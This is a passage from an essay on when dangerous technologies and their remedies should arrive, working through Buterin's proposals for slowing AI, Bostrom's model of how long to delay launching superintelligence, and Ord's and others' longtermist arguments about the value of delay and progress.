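The criticism he found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They said his plan would be fine if powerful AI were half a century away, but that AI as capable as people might be three years away and superintelligence three years after that. If the defences need twenty years of work at the present pace, people would have to work more than three times as fast to finish in six. Delaying superintelligence by two years would reduce that to two and a half times as fast.

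Buterin concedes that he had offered no specific plan for slowing the dangerous technology. He first proposes making people legally liable for harm done with AI. He would consider extending this to the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks, which would give them a reason to secure it. If liability proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. For instance, industrial AI chips might stop working unless three international bodies approved their use every week.

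He says a year of emergency effort could easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. He gives no evidence for that ratio, but a short pause would be enough only if work sped up by something like it. At the old pace, two extra years would complete only a tenth of the twenty years' work.

### Remedies that bring the hazard closer

Work on a remedy can also speed up the hazard, because the two often depend on the same knowledge. Researchers who study how a virus might become more contagious, in order to prepare a vaccine, may learn how to make it more contagious. Suppose a hazard would arrive six years before its remedy, and a programme brings the remedy forward by four years and the hazard by three. The period without a remedy shrinks by only one year, to five, and starts three years sooner. If the programme instead brings the hazard forward by five years, that period grows to seven.

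Sometimes the remedy can't come first. Drago accepts that nobody could have developed cyberdefence before the internet. But he replies that people with the same basic technology can still choose what to work on, and don't have to build bigger arrows before building bigger shields.

Whether this reply works depends on the pair of technologies. Indoor air filters protect people from an engineered virus but don't help anyone make one, so a funder can speed them up without much worry. Sandberg thinks the approach works best when a protective technology acts directly on the problem and improves on something that already exists. He expects it to work less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are hard to predict. That is a large concession, because AI, the technology Buterin's critics fear most, is general-purpose.

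### Defences that help attackers

In the 1980s Ronald Reagan proposed a shield against long-range missiles. Nielsen recalls that many analysts thought it would make nuclear war more likely, even though it looked purely defensive. If the United States no longer had to fear retaliation, it might be more willing to strike first, and the Soviet Union might do something rash in response. Bringing such a shield forward would reduce one danger but create another, which the simple sum for the exposed interval leaves out.

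Nielsen finds this sort of ambiguity in many places. Some people see geoengineering as a defence against climate change, while Bostrom has warned against forms of it that would let one person alter the climate drastically. Nielsen has heard well-informed people call brain–computer interfaces obviously defensive and others call them obviously offensive. He worries that funders who choose projects for being "defensive" may cause more problems than they solve.

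He still thinks some cases are clear, such as fire-retardant building materials and safer aircraft, and on balance he counts vaccines as protective. *Beyond Defensive Technology* asks whether people could design technologies that operate only when somebody is using them for defence. Buterin proposes spreading defences widely. If any modern clinic can make a vaccine from published instructions, no government can easily withhold it. But this wouldn't have settled the argument over Reagan's shield, where people worried about what its owner might do next. Anyone who gives this reply therefore concedes that a funder often can't tell from a technology's design alone whether it is defensive, and must also ask who will have it and what they want.

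### Picking the wrong technologies

Inventors and officials have badly misjudged what a technology would do. Sandberg recounts that when someone asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, he answered that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that don't reflect radar. Officials told him the work had no significant military value, and the censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to develop a stealth bomber.

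Nielsen applies the same criticism to Bostrom's early list. He suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as a way to reduce risk, and he wonders whether people's judgements just depend on which danger they are discussing, which in 2002 was nanotechnology. But he doesn't think Bostrom was clearly wrong, and he finds it at least plausible that superintelligence will prove essential for protection.

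Sandberg replies that some predictions are much easier than others. Long before anyone built a nuclear weapon, scientists could tell it would be far more destructive than ordinary explosives, because nuclear reactions release much more energy than chemical ones. Prediction is also easier when a technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly enough for people to watch its effects.

He adds that a protective technology can go ahead even if most funders misjudge it, because it needs only one willing funder. Suppose ten funders independently consider a good project and each has a 70 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting it. The chance that at least one supports it is still about 97 per cent. Restraint is harder because every laboratory has to hold back. If ten laboratories each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous project is safe, there is a 40 per cent chance that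 at least one goes ahead.

The argument about funders assumes that the project is protective. If it only looks protective, a single mistaken funder can start it, just as a single mistaken laboratory can. Sandberg's point therefore covers good projects that funders overlook, but not bad ones they mistake for good.

A safer choice is a defence that works without anyone having to predict the particular hazard. Air filters, for example, work against viruses that nobody has thought of yet. For more specific defences, Nielsen suggests that independent people with varied backgrounds should keep re-evaluating whether a technology reduces risk. He is also tempted by the idea of responding only to imminent or very well understood problems. This would avoid many mistakes, but it would leave less time to put a remedy in place before the hazard arrives.

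### Whether the order is fixed too

Barnett and colleagues also think that technologies arrive in a roughly fixed order. They point out that the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency and the number zero.

Drago replies that the peoples of Mexico and Central America put wheels on toys but never on carts, although they built long paved roads. The Greeks made a machine for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody built anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. These are large differences in order, and we can't tell from a list of inventions that two civilisations shared by 1519 which came first in each. But nobody planned these differences, so they don't prove that anyone could change the order deliberately.

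Part of the order is fixed, since nobody could have made a telescope before learning to make clear glass. But Sandberg notes that a technology can go undeveloped long after it becomes possible, as semaphore did, until somebody puts in the money or effort. Many technologies also develop slowly and independently of one another, so they could easily arrive in a different order.

Rivalry between states may limit how far the order can be changed, even where the science allows it. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model when competing states deploy a technology before they have learned how to limit its risks. In their model, if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind isn't very capable, that state doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. So a state's willingness to wait for a way to limit the risks can depend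 on its relations with its rivals, and improving those relations might affect the order as much as a research grant would.

Those who want to change the order in which technologies arrive need to change only a small part of it. Barnett and colleagues claim only that the order is *roughly* fixed, which leaves room for two technologies due six years apart to swap places.

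## Timing judged by the interests of people now alive

When the town postpones its bridge, the ferry passengers lose time, but most of them live to use the bridge. Delay is more serious for a technology that could stop people dying of old age, because anyone who dies while waiting loses everything it would have given her. But if the technology might also kill everyone, a delay that makes it safer could save far more people than die waiting. Bostrom's working paper on superintelligence contains the most developed model of this choice.

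About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence that served human interests could cure disease and reverse ageing, but he accepts that launching one might wipe out humanity. He compares the launch to heart surgery on a patient who will die without it, whereas other writers have compared it to Russian roulette. The patient may die during the operation, but if he waits for a better surgeon, he may die before one is available.

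In the paper, Bostrom counts only effects on people who are already alive. He leaves out future generations and what he calls arcane matters, such as aliens, digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation. He doesn't claim that this is the right moral view all things considered, and he says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own. *Superintelligence 27*, an earlier set of reading-group notes on his 2014 book, lists the person-affecting perspective as a reason for speed, since advanced technology might save people who would otherwise die this century.

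### Launch now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. Without it, the average person alive has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that everyone's yearly risk of dying stays at the level of a healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country, about 1 in 1,400, which gives an average of 1,400 more years. If the launch has a chance *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

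(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97.1 per cent. If success would add only 20 years, the 1,400 becomes 60 and the break-even risk falls to 33.3 per cent.

A 97 per cent risk of immediate death with a 3 per cent chance of living 1,400 years gives an average of 42 years, but hardly anyone would swap an ordinary life for it. When a reader objected to the figure on the forum where Bostrom had posted the paper, Bostrom replied that calling such a risk acceptable would be misleading. He meant only that launching would raise life expectancy, and he had seen opponents of AI suggest otherwise.

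### When waiting stops being worthwhile

If safety research lowers the risk over time, people can also launch later. Let *p* be the current chance that a launch kills everyone, *m*₀ the yearly chance of dying before the launch (1/40), and *m*₁ the yearly chance of dying after a successful one (1/1,400).

Someone who waits a year has a chance *m*₀ of dying first. That costs her the long life only if the launch would have worked, so the expected loss is *m*₀(1 − *p*) of a long life. But she gets the year of ordinary life whatever happens later, and one year is worth *m*₁ of a long life. Waiting therefore pays while

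yearly fall in *p* > *m*₀(1 − *p*) − *m*₁.

This is the waiting condition again, except that the main cost of a year's delay is now the people who die during it.

Suppose the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth every year. A tenth over a whole year means that the risk is falling at a rate of about 10.5 per cent a year at any moment, or 2.1 percentage points a year at the start. The right-hand side is 2.5 per cent of 0.8, less 0.07 points, which is about 1.9 points. So waiting pays, but only just. As the risk falls, each further year removes less of it, and the two sides meet when

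0.1054 × *p* = 0.025 × (1 − *p*) − 0.0007,

which gives *p* = 18.6 per cent. The risk takes about eight months to fall that far from 20 per cent, and Bostrom's table gives the same delay.

The stopping point doesn't depend on where the risk started. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, people should still wait until it falls to 18.6 per cent, which takes 9.4 years. About a fifth of them die in the meantime, but someone alive at the start has a 64 per cent chance of living until the launch and surviving it, compared with 50 per cent if the launch happens straight away.

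### How many people die during the delay

In this model, people die at a constant rate of one in forty a year. That fits an average of 40 remaining years, but it means about 200 million people would die in the first year. The real number is about 62 million (170,000 a day), or roughly 0.76 per cent of the people alive, because most people now alive will die decades from now, when they are old.

The difference hardly matters if the choice is between launching now and never, but it matters a great deal for a short delay. If we put 0.76 per cent into the waiting condition in place of 2.5, a year's wait loses about half a percentage point when the risk is 20 per cent, and the research still removes about two. Waiting would then be worthwhile until the risk fell to about 6 per cent, which takes eleven years instead of eight months. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because the death rate among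 people now alive will rise as they age, but the best delay is clearly several years. Bostrom asks readers not to fixate on his specific numbers, but the 2.5 per cent figure matters more than most because it makes the basic model's case for an early launch look stronger than it is.

### Discounting, better lives and diminishing returns

Bostrom adds further assumptions one at a time. The table shows the best delay when the risk falls by a tenth a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

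| Assumption added | Risk starts at 20 per cent | Risk starts at 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Only years of life count | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Future years count for 3 per cent less per year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | No delay | 6.7 years |
| Extra years have diminishing value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting future years reduces the value of a much longer life. At 3 per cent a year, 1,400 expected years count as only about 33, while the 40 years that people already expect count as about 18. If the choice is to launch now or never, the break-even risk falls from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent. The 97 per cent figure, the most striking in the paper, therefore depends on people valuing a year of life centuries from now as much as next year.

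If life is better after the launch, the best delay is shorter, because waiting also postpones the better life. This also reverses the effect of impatience. If life becomes twice as good and the risk starts at 50 per cent, the best delay is 7.7 years at a discount rate of 1.5 per cent but 5.7 years at 5 per cent. Even if life after the launch were infinitely good, it would still be best to wait about three and a half years when the risk starts at 50 per cent, because people have to survive the launch to enjoy it.

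The last row allows for people's caution about risking their lives. Few people would accept a coin toss that doubles their remaining years on heads and kills them on tails. Bostrom uses an estimate from health economics that doubling the length of a life makes it only about 1.7 times as valuable, so the toss is a bad bet. Allowing for this caution lengthens the delay only slightly.

### Swift to harbour, slow to berth

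So far the model assumes that superintelligence is ready to launch today. Bostrom next divides the wait into the time before anyone has a system capable of superintelligence and a deliberate pause between having the system and deploying it widely. He expects safety research to go much faster during the pause, because researchers could test the actual system instead of guessing what it will be like, and use it to help with the research.

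In one of his scenarios, the system will be ready in five years, and until then safety research lowers the risk by 5 per cent a year. If people then pause, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about three and a half months, 25 per cent for the next year, 5 per cent for five years, and 2 per cent after that. The first sixteen months of the pause cut the risk nearly in half, and the next five years remove less than a quarter of what remains. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the best pause is 1.3 years. If people could also speed up the work before the pause, the best plan would be to have the system ready immediately and still pause for 1.3 years. At a starting risk of 80 per cent, speeding up that work no longer helps, and the best pause is 2.2 years.

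Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". One of his readers compared it to accelerating towards a cliff edge and pulling the handbrake at the last second. The plan requires somebody to pause, and it depends on safety research speeding up once the system exists. That speed-up is plausible, but the rates Bostrom uses are only illustrative. He thinks the safest kind of pause is one in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions, because the pause ends when a rival catches up. But he also says that any such lead is only a few months, which is shorter than the 1.3 years in his scenario. If a developer hurries to build the system and then can't pause, it has taken on the risk of hurrying without the benefit of the pause.

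Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could be worse than none. If it comes too early, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. If it exempts the military, work may move into secret programmes where people care less about safety. If it stops AI developers while computer chips and algorithms keep improving, progress may jump dangerously when the pause ends. A pause may also never end. Bostrom mentions a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait one more minute.

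A reader objected that many of these are ways of failing to get a pause, so they don't count against a pause that works. That's fair, but people who campaign for a pause can't be sure of getting the one they designed, just as people who launch a superintelligence can't be sure of getting one that cures them. Both plans should be judged by their likely results, including the ways they could fail.

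### The guesses behind the model

The results depend heavily on the figure of 1,400 years. Bostrom told a reader that he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily", to illustrate how much risk a longer life could outweigh. If success adds only 20 years to the average life, then under the basic model it is best to wait until the risk falls to about 6 per cent, which takes nearly eleven years if the risk starts at 20 per cent.

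The model also gives the long life to everyone. Another reader asked what would happen if only billionaires got it. If 3,000 people live for 1,400 years, they raise the world average by less than five hours. If one person in a hundred lives that long, the average rises to about 54 years, and the break-even risk for launching now rather than never is about 25 per cent. Some readers also feared outcomes worse than death, such as a few powerful people using superintelligence to keep everyone else in servitude. The worst outcome in the model is that everyone dies at once.

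Superintelligence might not be the only way to live longer. Bostrom agrees that if people became confident that medicine would slow ageing by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to wait fifty years for a safe launch. A reader reasonably complained that he never estimates how likely such a medical advance is, although it could change his answer by decades. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine has been slow so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

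Nobody knows how quickly safety research lowers the risk, and the best delay is longest when the rate is moderate. In the basic model, with a starting risk of 50 per cent, it is best to launch at once if the risk falls by 1 per cent a year, because waiting achieves too little. The best delay is 9.4 years if the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, but only 1.7 years if it falls by 90 per cent a year, because most of the risk is soon gone.

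Someone who doesn't know whether the rate is 1 or 10 per cent can still compare waiting with launching at once. If she waits 9.4 years and the rate is 10 per cent, life expectancy is about 210 years higher than if she had launched at once. If the rate is 1 per cent, it is about 90 years lower. On these numbers, waiting is the better bet if the chance of the faster rate is at least one in three, and she can stop waiting early if the research is making no progress.

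Bostrom partly addresses this by adding safety tests. In this version nobody knows the initial risk, which could be anything from 1 to 99 per cent, and a dangerous system is more likely to fail each test. People launch when the results look good enough, rather than on a fixed date. This lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 in one scenario and shortens it from 6.3 years to 4.2 in another. As he says, the tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

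### Old and young

The best date for the average person can be a bad one for almost every individual. Suppose length of life is all that matters and the risk of dying from the technology's launch falls by a tenth each year. An old woman with a one in ten chance of dying each year should stop waiting when that risk reaches about 48 per cent. A healthy twenty-year-old's yearly chance of dying is already about 1 in 1,400, so she loses nothing by waiting at first and gains from any fall in the risk. Launching at 48 per cent would suit the old woman but give the twenty-year-old almost an even chance of losing some sixty years.

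Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off, as some moral theories do, favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, ill, poor or miserable have less to lose and many of them won't live long enough for a later one. He doesn't calculate how much earlier. He thinks people's concern for their families makes little difference, since grandparents and grandchildren worry about each other.

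His argument depends on who counts as worse off. On the "full cup" view, dying before about seventy is a misfortune, but living much longer adds little. The young would then have the stronger claim, and the launch should come considerably later. He rejects this view, suspecting that extra years seem unappealing only because old age now brings pain and loneliness. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged eighty and over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but it doesn't show whose claim is stronger.

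Another problem is that Bostrom judges who is worse off by how long people would live without superintelligence. In rich countries, this makes people of about eighty count as worse off than today's children, who will probably live longer. But if the launch fails, the children will have had the shortest lives. Someone who gives priority to those whose lives actually turn out worst would therefore put extra weight on avoiding a failed launch and want to wait longer than Bostrom suggests.

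Age doesn't determine what people think about timing. The mathematician Häggström, who is 58, replies in *Full speed ahead* (2026) that he finds arguments for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances. He worries that AI will kill him before he is 65.

### Operating on people who haven't agreed

A surgeon may take a large risk with a patient's life if the patient agrees to it, but a failed launch would kill billions of people who hadn't agreed, including many who would have refused. In a comment on Bostrom's forum post, Jan Kulveit objected that the analysis puts a utilitarian planner in the patient's place. He added that people want things besides long and healthy lives. They may also want their children to be happy or the world not to end. Bostrom replied that the patient would still make the final decision, and that one can work out the consequences of a choice without saying who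 should make it.

He is right that calculating the risks and benefits of an operation is different from performing it. But the comparison with surgery makes the risk seem more acceptable than the calculation alone does, because we imagine a patient who has consented. Hospitals don't operate on unwilling patients, even when surgery would raise their life expectancy. One reader pointed out that many people find the pursuit of immortality repellent. They would face the same chance of being killed without wanting the benefit.

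A launch that needed everybody's consent would never happen, because one refusal would stop it. People dying of old age haven't consented to a delay either. Bostrom's readers argued about whether a delay harms these people. One said that a government that forcibly blocks a cure harms the patients who die, just as a gunman would if he stopped a surgeon from operating. Another answered that a patient can sue the factory whose pollution gave him cancer, but not the scientist who retired a year before she would have found the cure.

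A laboratory that spends an extra year on tests is more like the scientist in these examples, while a government that bans the work is more like the gunman. But the ban is easier to justify if the operation might blow up the hospital, because stopping the surgeon then also protects the other patients. Many people who think it wrong to block a cure would think it right to evacuate the hospital.

Societies usually settle shared risks through laws and elected governments, without requiring everyone to agree. A fair vote wouldn't satisfy people who think others may not risk their lives without permission, but it would give them a say. They have no say if a company does Bostrom's calculation itself and launches when the result favors launching.

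### Leaving out future people

If everyone alive became infertile but lived happily until they died, nothing of value would be lost on the assumptions of Bostrom's model. Oliver Habryka, another commenter, thinks practically any politician would call that outcome a catastrophe. He also asks what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned this way. If people with 40 years left had been offered a 5 per cent chance of 1,400 years and a 95 per cent chance of extinction, under the basic model they should have accepted, since they could expect 70 years. If several generations had taken that gamble, we almost certainly wouldn't be here.

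Bostrom answered that concern for existing people could be one part of a more complicated moral view, so it is worth studying separately. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations. Another reader supported him by citing a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked directly about human extinction didn't find it uniquely bad. But the spending doesn't contradict Habryka's claim, which was only that people care strongly about the future of humanity. People can care less about future generations than about those alive now and still mind if there are none.

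Even a little concern for future generations can justify a much longer delay. One reader recalculated the basic model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for their descendants' sake. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, people who care only about themselves do best to wait eight months, and can then expect about 1,120 more years of life. If they accept about 1,010 years instead, they can wait eleven years, which reduces the risk at launch from 18.6 per cent to about 6. The reader also found a misprint in Bostrom's table, where a delay of 14.3 years should be about 31.

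In an earlier paper, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more. He worried that spreading safety techniques might therefore not always reduce existential risk. Someone who had held back only because a launch was too dangerous for him might go ahead once it was a little safer, even though it was still too dangerous for everyone else.

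The same reader who recalculated the delays also pointed out that, because the model leaves out future people, a launch with an 18.6 per cent chance of killing everyone comes out the same as one that is certain to kill 18.6 per cent of us. Anyone who cares about later generations should prefer the second, because the survivors could have children. Yet most people would think it monstrous to kill more than a billion people so that the rest could live longer, so the reader concluded that the first launch must be at least as bad. Bostrom replied that actively killing people may be morally different from letting technology proceed, even if the expected results are the same. He may be right, but the difference is harder to see when somebody chooses to launch a system knowing the odds.

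### The date changes who is born

Different launch dates would produce different future people, as with the bridge, so it is hard to extend a person-affecting view to them by asking whether a given date would be better or worse for them. After a successful launch, for example, some couples would put off having children because they expected to live for centuries. Within a few generations, almost nobody born under one launch date would have been born under the other.

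Suppose a hurried launch succeeds but does lasting damage that ten more years of work would have prevented. A woman born fifty years later has a hard life because of it, though one she is glad to have. The hurry didn't make her worse off, because with ten more years of work she would never have been born. The same reasoning applies to a delay. Suppose a child born eight years into it dies of a disease that a superintelligence would have cured. An earlier launch probably wouldn't have saved her, because her parents would have had a different child or none. If harm means making a particular person worse off, neither the hurried launch nor the delay harmed these people.

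If a child is born before the launch, postponing it further can harm her. So the group whose interests count on this view, the people now alive, changes over time. The people alive today will grow older and die at a higher rate, but by the time the launch is due, hundreds of millions of children will have joined them, few of them close to death. If planners reconsider every year and include the newcomers, they will want to wait longer than the original planners intended. In Bostrom's model, this wouldn't postpone the launch for ever, as one reader feared it would, because the risk keeps falling until waiting is no longer worthwhile. But the launch could still be postponed repeatedly, past the date today's old people were counting on.

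We could take future people into account by comparing how well people live under each timetable, whoever they are, as an impersonal theorist would. This easily explains what was wrong with the hurried launch, but it gives up the idea that a bad outcome must be bad for someone in particular. We could instead count what people alive today want for their descendants. A man who hopes for great-grandchildren doesn't care which particular people they turn out to be, so he can object to the hurried launch on their behalf. But then future people's lives matter only as much as people alive today care about them.

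## Timing judged over the whole human future

People's hopes for their descendants are a poor guide to how much those descendants matter. On the impersonal view, future people count in their own right, and there could be an enormous number of them. A delay of a few years then looks tiny compared with the whole human future, which is the best argument for calling the timing of a technology trivial.

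### Ten trillion lives a second

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) opens with an apparent argument for hurrying. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, has roughly ten trillion stars. Suppose people with very advanced technology could settle it, with ten billion people around each star, each living about a century. Every century of delay would then lose a hundred billion trillion lives. That is more than ten trillion lives a second, or over a thousand times the number of people now alive. If computers could run conscious minds, Bostrom puts the loss at about 10²⁹ lives a second.

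The delay wouldn't make any of these people worse off, because they would never exist. A total utilitarian still counts their absence as a loss if their lives would have been worth living. Bostrom thinks many other views lead to the same conclusion if they add up the good of different people and don't heavily discount the future.

These numbers seem to make speed more important than almost anything else. But humanity might also destroy itself and never settle anywhere. Suppose that the settled future would last a billion years. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point then adds, on average,

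0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 10,000,000 years.

So it would be worth waiting up to about ten million years to gain that one percentage point. The exact figure is a little higher, because a delay loses nothing if humanity dies out anyway. If waiting raises the chance of survival from 80 to 81 per cent, the break-even delay is about 12.3 million years.

The town's bridge had a hundred years of use ahead and a 20 per cent risk of collapse, so another year's work had to remove at least 0.8 percentage points of risk to justify the delay. With a billion years ahead, a reduction of one part in a billion would be more than enough. Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk should be a utilitarian's "priority number one, two, three and four".

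On this view, the date matters less than safety, but it still matters. A year's delay that doesn't change the risk loses more than 300 billion billion lives. If two timetables are equally safe, an impersonal theorist should strongly prefer the earlier one.

But two timetables are rarely equally safe to within one part in a billion. The date a technology arrives can change the risk by far more than that, especially if the technology needs a remedy. In the earlier example of a hazard with a 3 per cent yearly risk, bringing the remedy forward by four years lowered the total risk from about 17 per cent to about 6. If the catastrophe would be extinction, that eleven-point reduction is worth more than 100 million years of delay. Bostrom's calculation shows that the years lost by waiting matter very little compared with a change in risk, but a different date may itself change the risk.

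### Galaxies out of reach

Space is expanding faster and faster, so waiting also puts galaxies permanently out of reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that a signal sent from Earth today could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies. We lose about three of them every year, or roughly one part in five billion. A delay of a million years would lose 0.02 per cent of the total, and a delay of a billion years about 20 per cent. After about 150 billion years, travellers could reach only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group.

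On this measure, a one-percentage-point rise in the chance of survival is worth about 50 million years of delay. This is five times Bostrom's figure, because Ord counts lost galaxies while Bostrom counts lost years of use. According to Ord, postponing departure by a year would be worthwhile if it made the ships one part in five billion faster, or improved what people did in each galaxy by the same proportion. In *The Precipice* (2020) he rejects "a grand strategy of haste" for this reason.

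Ord says that for most purposes the share of galaxies lost matters more than the number. He is right if the choice is between speed and safety, because a better chance of survival applies to all 20 billion galaxies. But if someone could bring the departure forward by a year without affecting anything else, they would save three galaxies, and those three would be worth just as much however many others there are.

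His figures also depend on the standard model of cosmology, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. He accepts that this isn't settled. If it is wrong, these limits may not apply.

### Advancing everything by a year

Bostrom's calculation assumes that a year's delay shortens the future by a year, as it would if the future ended at a fixed date, such as when the stars burn out. But if humanity is going to end itself, a delay might postpone that end too. Ord explores this possibility in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024), where he asks what would happen if science, technology, institutions and morals were all a year ahead of where they would have been.

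Suppose life is worth 1 in the first year, 2 in the second and so on up to 10, when humanity ends. The total is 55. If all progress comes a year earlier, people skip the year worth 1 and begin with the year worth 2. If an asteroid ends humanity on a fixed date, they still get ten years, the last worth 11, and the total rises to 65. If an invention kills them instead, they reach it a year sooner and get only nine years, so the total falls to 54.

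| What happens a year sooner | Value of each year | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 to 10 | 55 |
| All progress, with the end date fixed | 2 to 11 | 65 |
| All progress, and the end | 2 to 10 | 54 |
| Only the fatal invention | 1 to 9 | 45 |

Ord compares the total of 54 to an album that gets better as it goes on. Someone who skips an early track reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song.

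He gives general formulas in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. Let *v*₀ be the value of a year now, *v*ₑ the value of a year at the end, and *d* the number of years by which progress advances. The gain is roughly

(*v*ₑ − *v*₀) × *d* if the end date is fixed, and

−*v*₀ × *d* if the end comes sooner too.

The first formula gives 9 for the example instead of the correct 10, because it leaves out the rise from 10 to 11 in the final year.

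Some ends to humanity, such as the sun burning out or an asteroid impact, would come at the same time however fast technology advances. Others, such as nuclear war or the exhaustion of a vital resource, might come sooner if progress were faster. Ord doesn't say which kind is more likely, and he stresses that he isn't arguing against progress. He objects that historians can show how much progress has improved people's lives without showing whether it also brings humanity's end closer.

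He thinks economists miss this because they often model progress as continuing for ever, so there is always a better year to bring forward. This reminds him of a Ponzi scheme. Pure time preference also hides the problem. If each year counts for 3 per cent less than the one before, the future worth 54 comes to about 46.3 and the one worth 55 to about 45.9, so a planner who discounts at that rate would choose the future worth 54.

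*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* replies that we should bet on progress anyway. A civilisation that lasts until some outside event destroys it has probably spread widely and governed itself well, so most of the value lies in futures whose end date is fixed. In Ord's own example, an advance gains 10 if the end date is fixed and loses 1 if it isn't, so it is worth making unless a self-inflicted end is more than ten times as likely. The post concedes that such an end might be fifteen times as likely. It also acknowledges the worse problem that hurrying could itself cause a self-inflicted end, and humanity could then lose far more than a year.

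Ord's result is about moving everything at once, so it doesn't directly settle when any one technology should arrive. If only the fatal invention comes a year sooner, people lose the year worth 10, which would have been their best. If only that invention comes a year later, they gain a year worth 11 and the total rises to 66. A cure that arrives a year early and changes nothing else adds a year of its benefits without shortening the future. Ord points out that if advancing everything is bad and advancing some parts is good, then advancing the other parts is probably even worse than advancing everything, which is awkward for people who like progress in general.

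### Improvements that somebody would have made anyway

Suppose now that the value of each year reaches 10 in the tenth year and stays there for another million years, for a total of about 10 million. If the end date is fixed, advancing everything by a year adds 9, because people exchange a year worth 1 for another year worth 10. The gain would still be 9 if the future lasted a billion years. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds about 100,000, and would add a thousand times more in the billion-year future.

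Ord therefore thinks it is very hard for a pure advance to compete with reducing existential risk. If humanity has a million years ahead of it, moving everything forward by a year is worth about as much as improving the chance of survival by one part in a million. He suspects a one-year advance might take about a year's work by everyone alive, and he thinks the improvement in survival is much more achievable.

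Making every future year 1 per cent better would also be worth about 100,000 points, but only if nobody else would have made the improvement. If somebody else would have made it ten years later, during the long plateau, the benefit is a tenth of a point a year for ten years, or 1 point in total.

So inevitability can shrink the value of an improvement from 100,000 to 1. Ord thinks something like this is probably true of the agricultural revolution, since farming began independently in at least five parts of the world. Whoever started it first may have brought forward a permanent change that was coming anyway. Historians disagree more about whether the industrial revolution would have happened if it hadn't begun as it did. Preventing human extinction is different, because nobody else would have brought humanity back later.

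A short delay can still have permanent effects if it changes what happens afterwards. Ord considers the possibility that humanity's values become fixed at some point. Improving them a year before that point could affect millions of years, but any attempt after it would achieve nothing. If a technology fixes those values, when it arrives determines how long people have to improve them first.

In his doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), Nick Beckstead suggested a way to picture humanity's future. As Ord describes it, humanity's situation at any time is a point in a space with many dimensions, such as technological capacity, wisdom and how well people coordinate, and history is a path through that space. Ord adds that one has to decide whether following the same path at a different speed counts as a different future. Over millions of years, the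 speed matters much less than the path. But we shouldn't assume that a technology's date affects only the speed, because a technology that arrives before the institutions that could control it may send humanity down a different path.

### Whether faster progress is safer

Bostrom's figure of ten million years, and with it the case for patience, also depends on humanity becoming much safer once it gets through the present danger. Philosophers call this dangerous period the time of perils. If the risk of extinction instead stayed at 0.1 per cent a year for ever, humanity could expect to last only about 1,000 more years. A one-off cut of one percentage point in the risk of extinction would then be worth a delay of about ten years, so waiting twenty years for it would not be worthwhile.

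Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give an economic reason to expect such a period, but they draw a conclusion that favours speed. They start with the assumption that the yearly risk depends on which technologies people have. If *X* is the sum of the risk over all future time, the chance of survival is

*e*^(−*X*).

Suppose that humanity must spend a century at technology levels that carry a 0.2 per cent risk of catastrophe each year before it reaches safety. Its chance of surviving the century is about 82 per cent. If it can pass through the same levels in fifty years, the chance rises to about 90 per cent. If it stops halfway for good, a catastrophe will eventually happen. Sending the world back to 1924, for example, might lower the yearly risk at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

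They think risk will eventually fall because safety is a luxury good. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them, and they have more to lose by dying. A sensible planner would therefore accept risky technologies while society is poor and spend heavily on making them safe later. The yearly risk rises and then falls, a pattern they call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the curve some economists use for pollution. In their example, this happens even though the planner discounts the future by 2 per cent a year.

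That example puts today's risk at 0.1 per cent a year and the chance of long-term survival at about 65 per cent. Jumping ten years ahead removes about 1.1 percentage points from the sum of the yearly risks, which raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. By Bostrom's arithmetic, that increase is worth about seven million years. So if Trammell and Aschenbrenner are right, bringing all progress forward by ten years is worth far more than the ten years themselves.

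The conclusion holds only if each doubling of consumption improves people's lives by less than the doubling before. Otherwise even the best policy in the model leaves enough risk to make an eventual catastrophe certain. Safety spending must also be effective enough that people could lower the risk by keeping their consumption steady and spending all further growth on protection.

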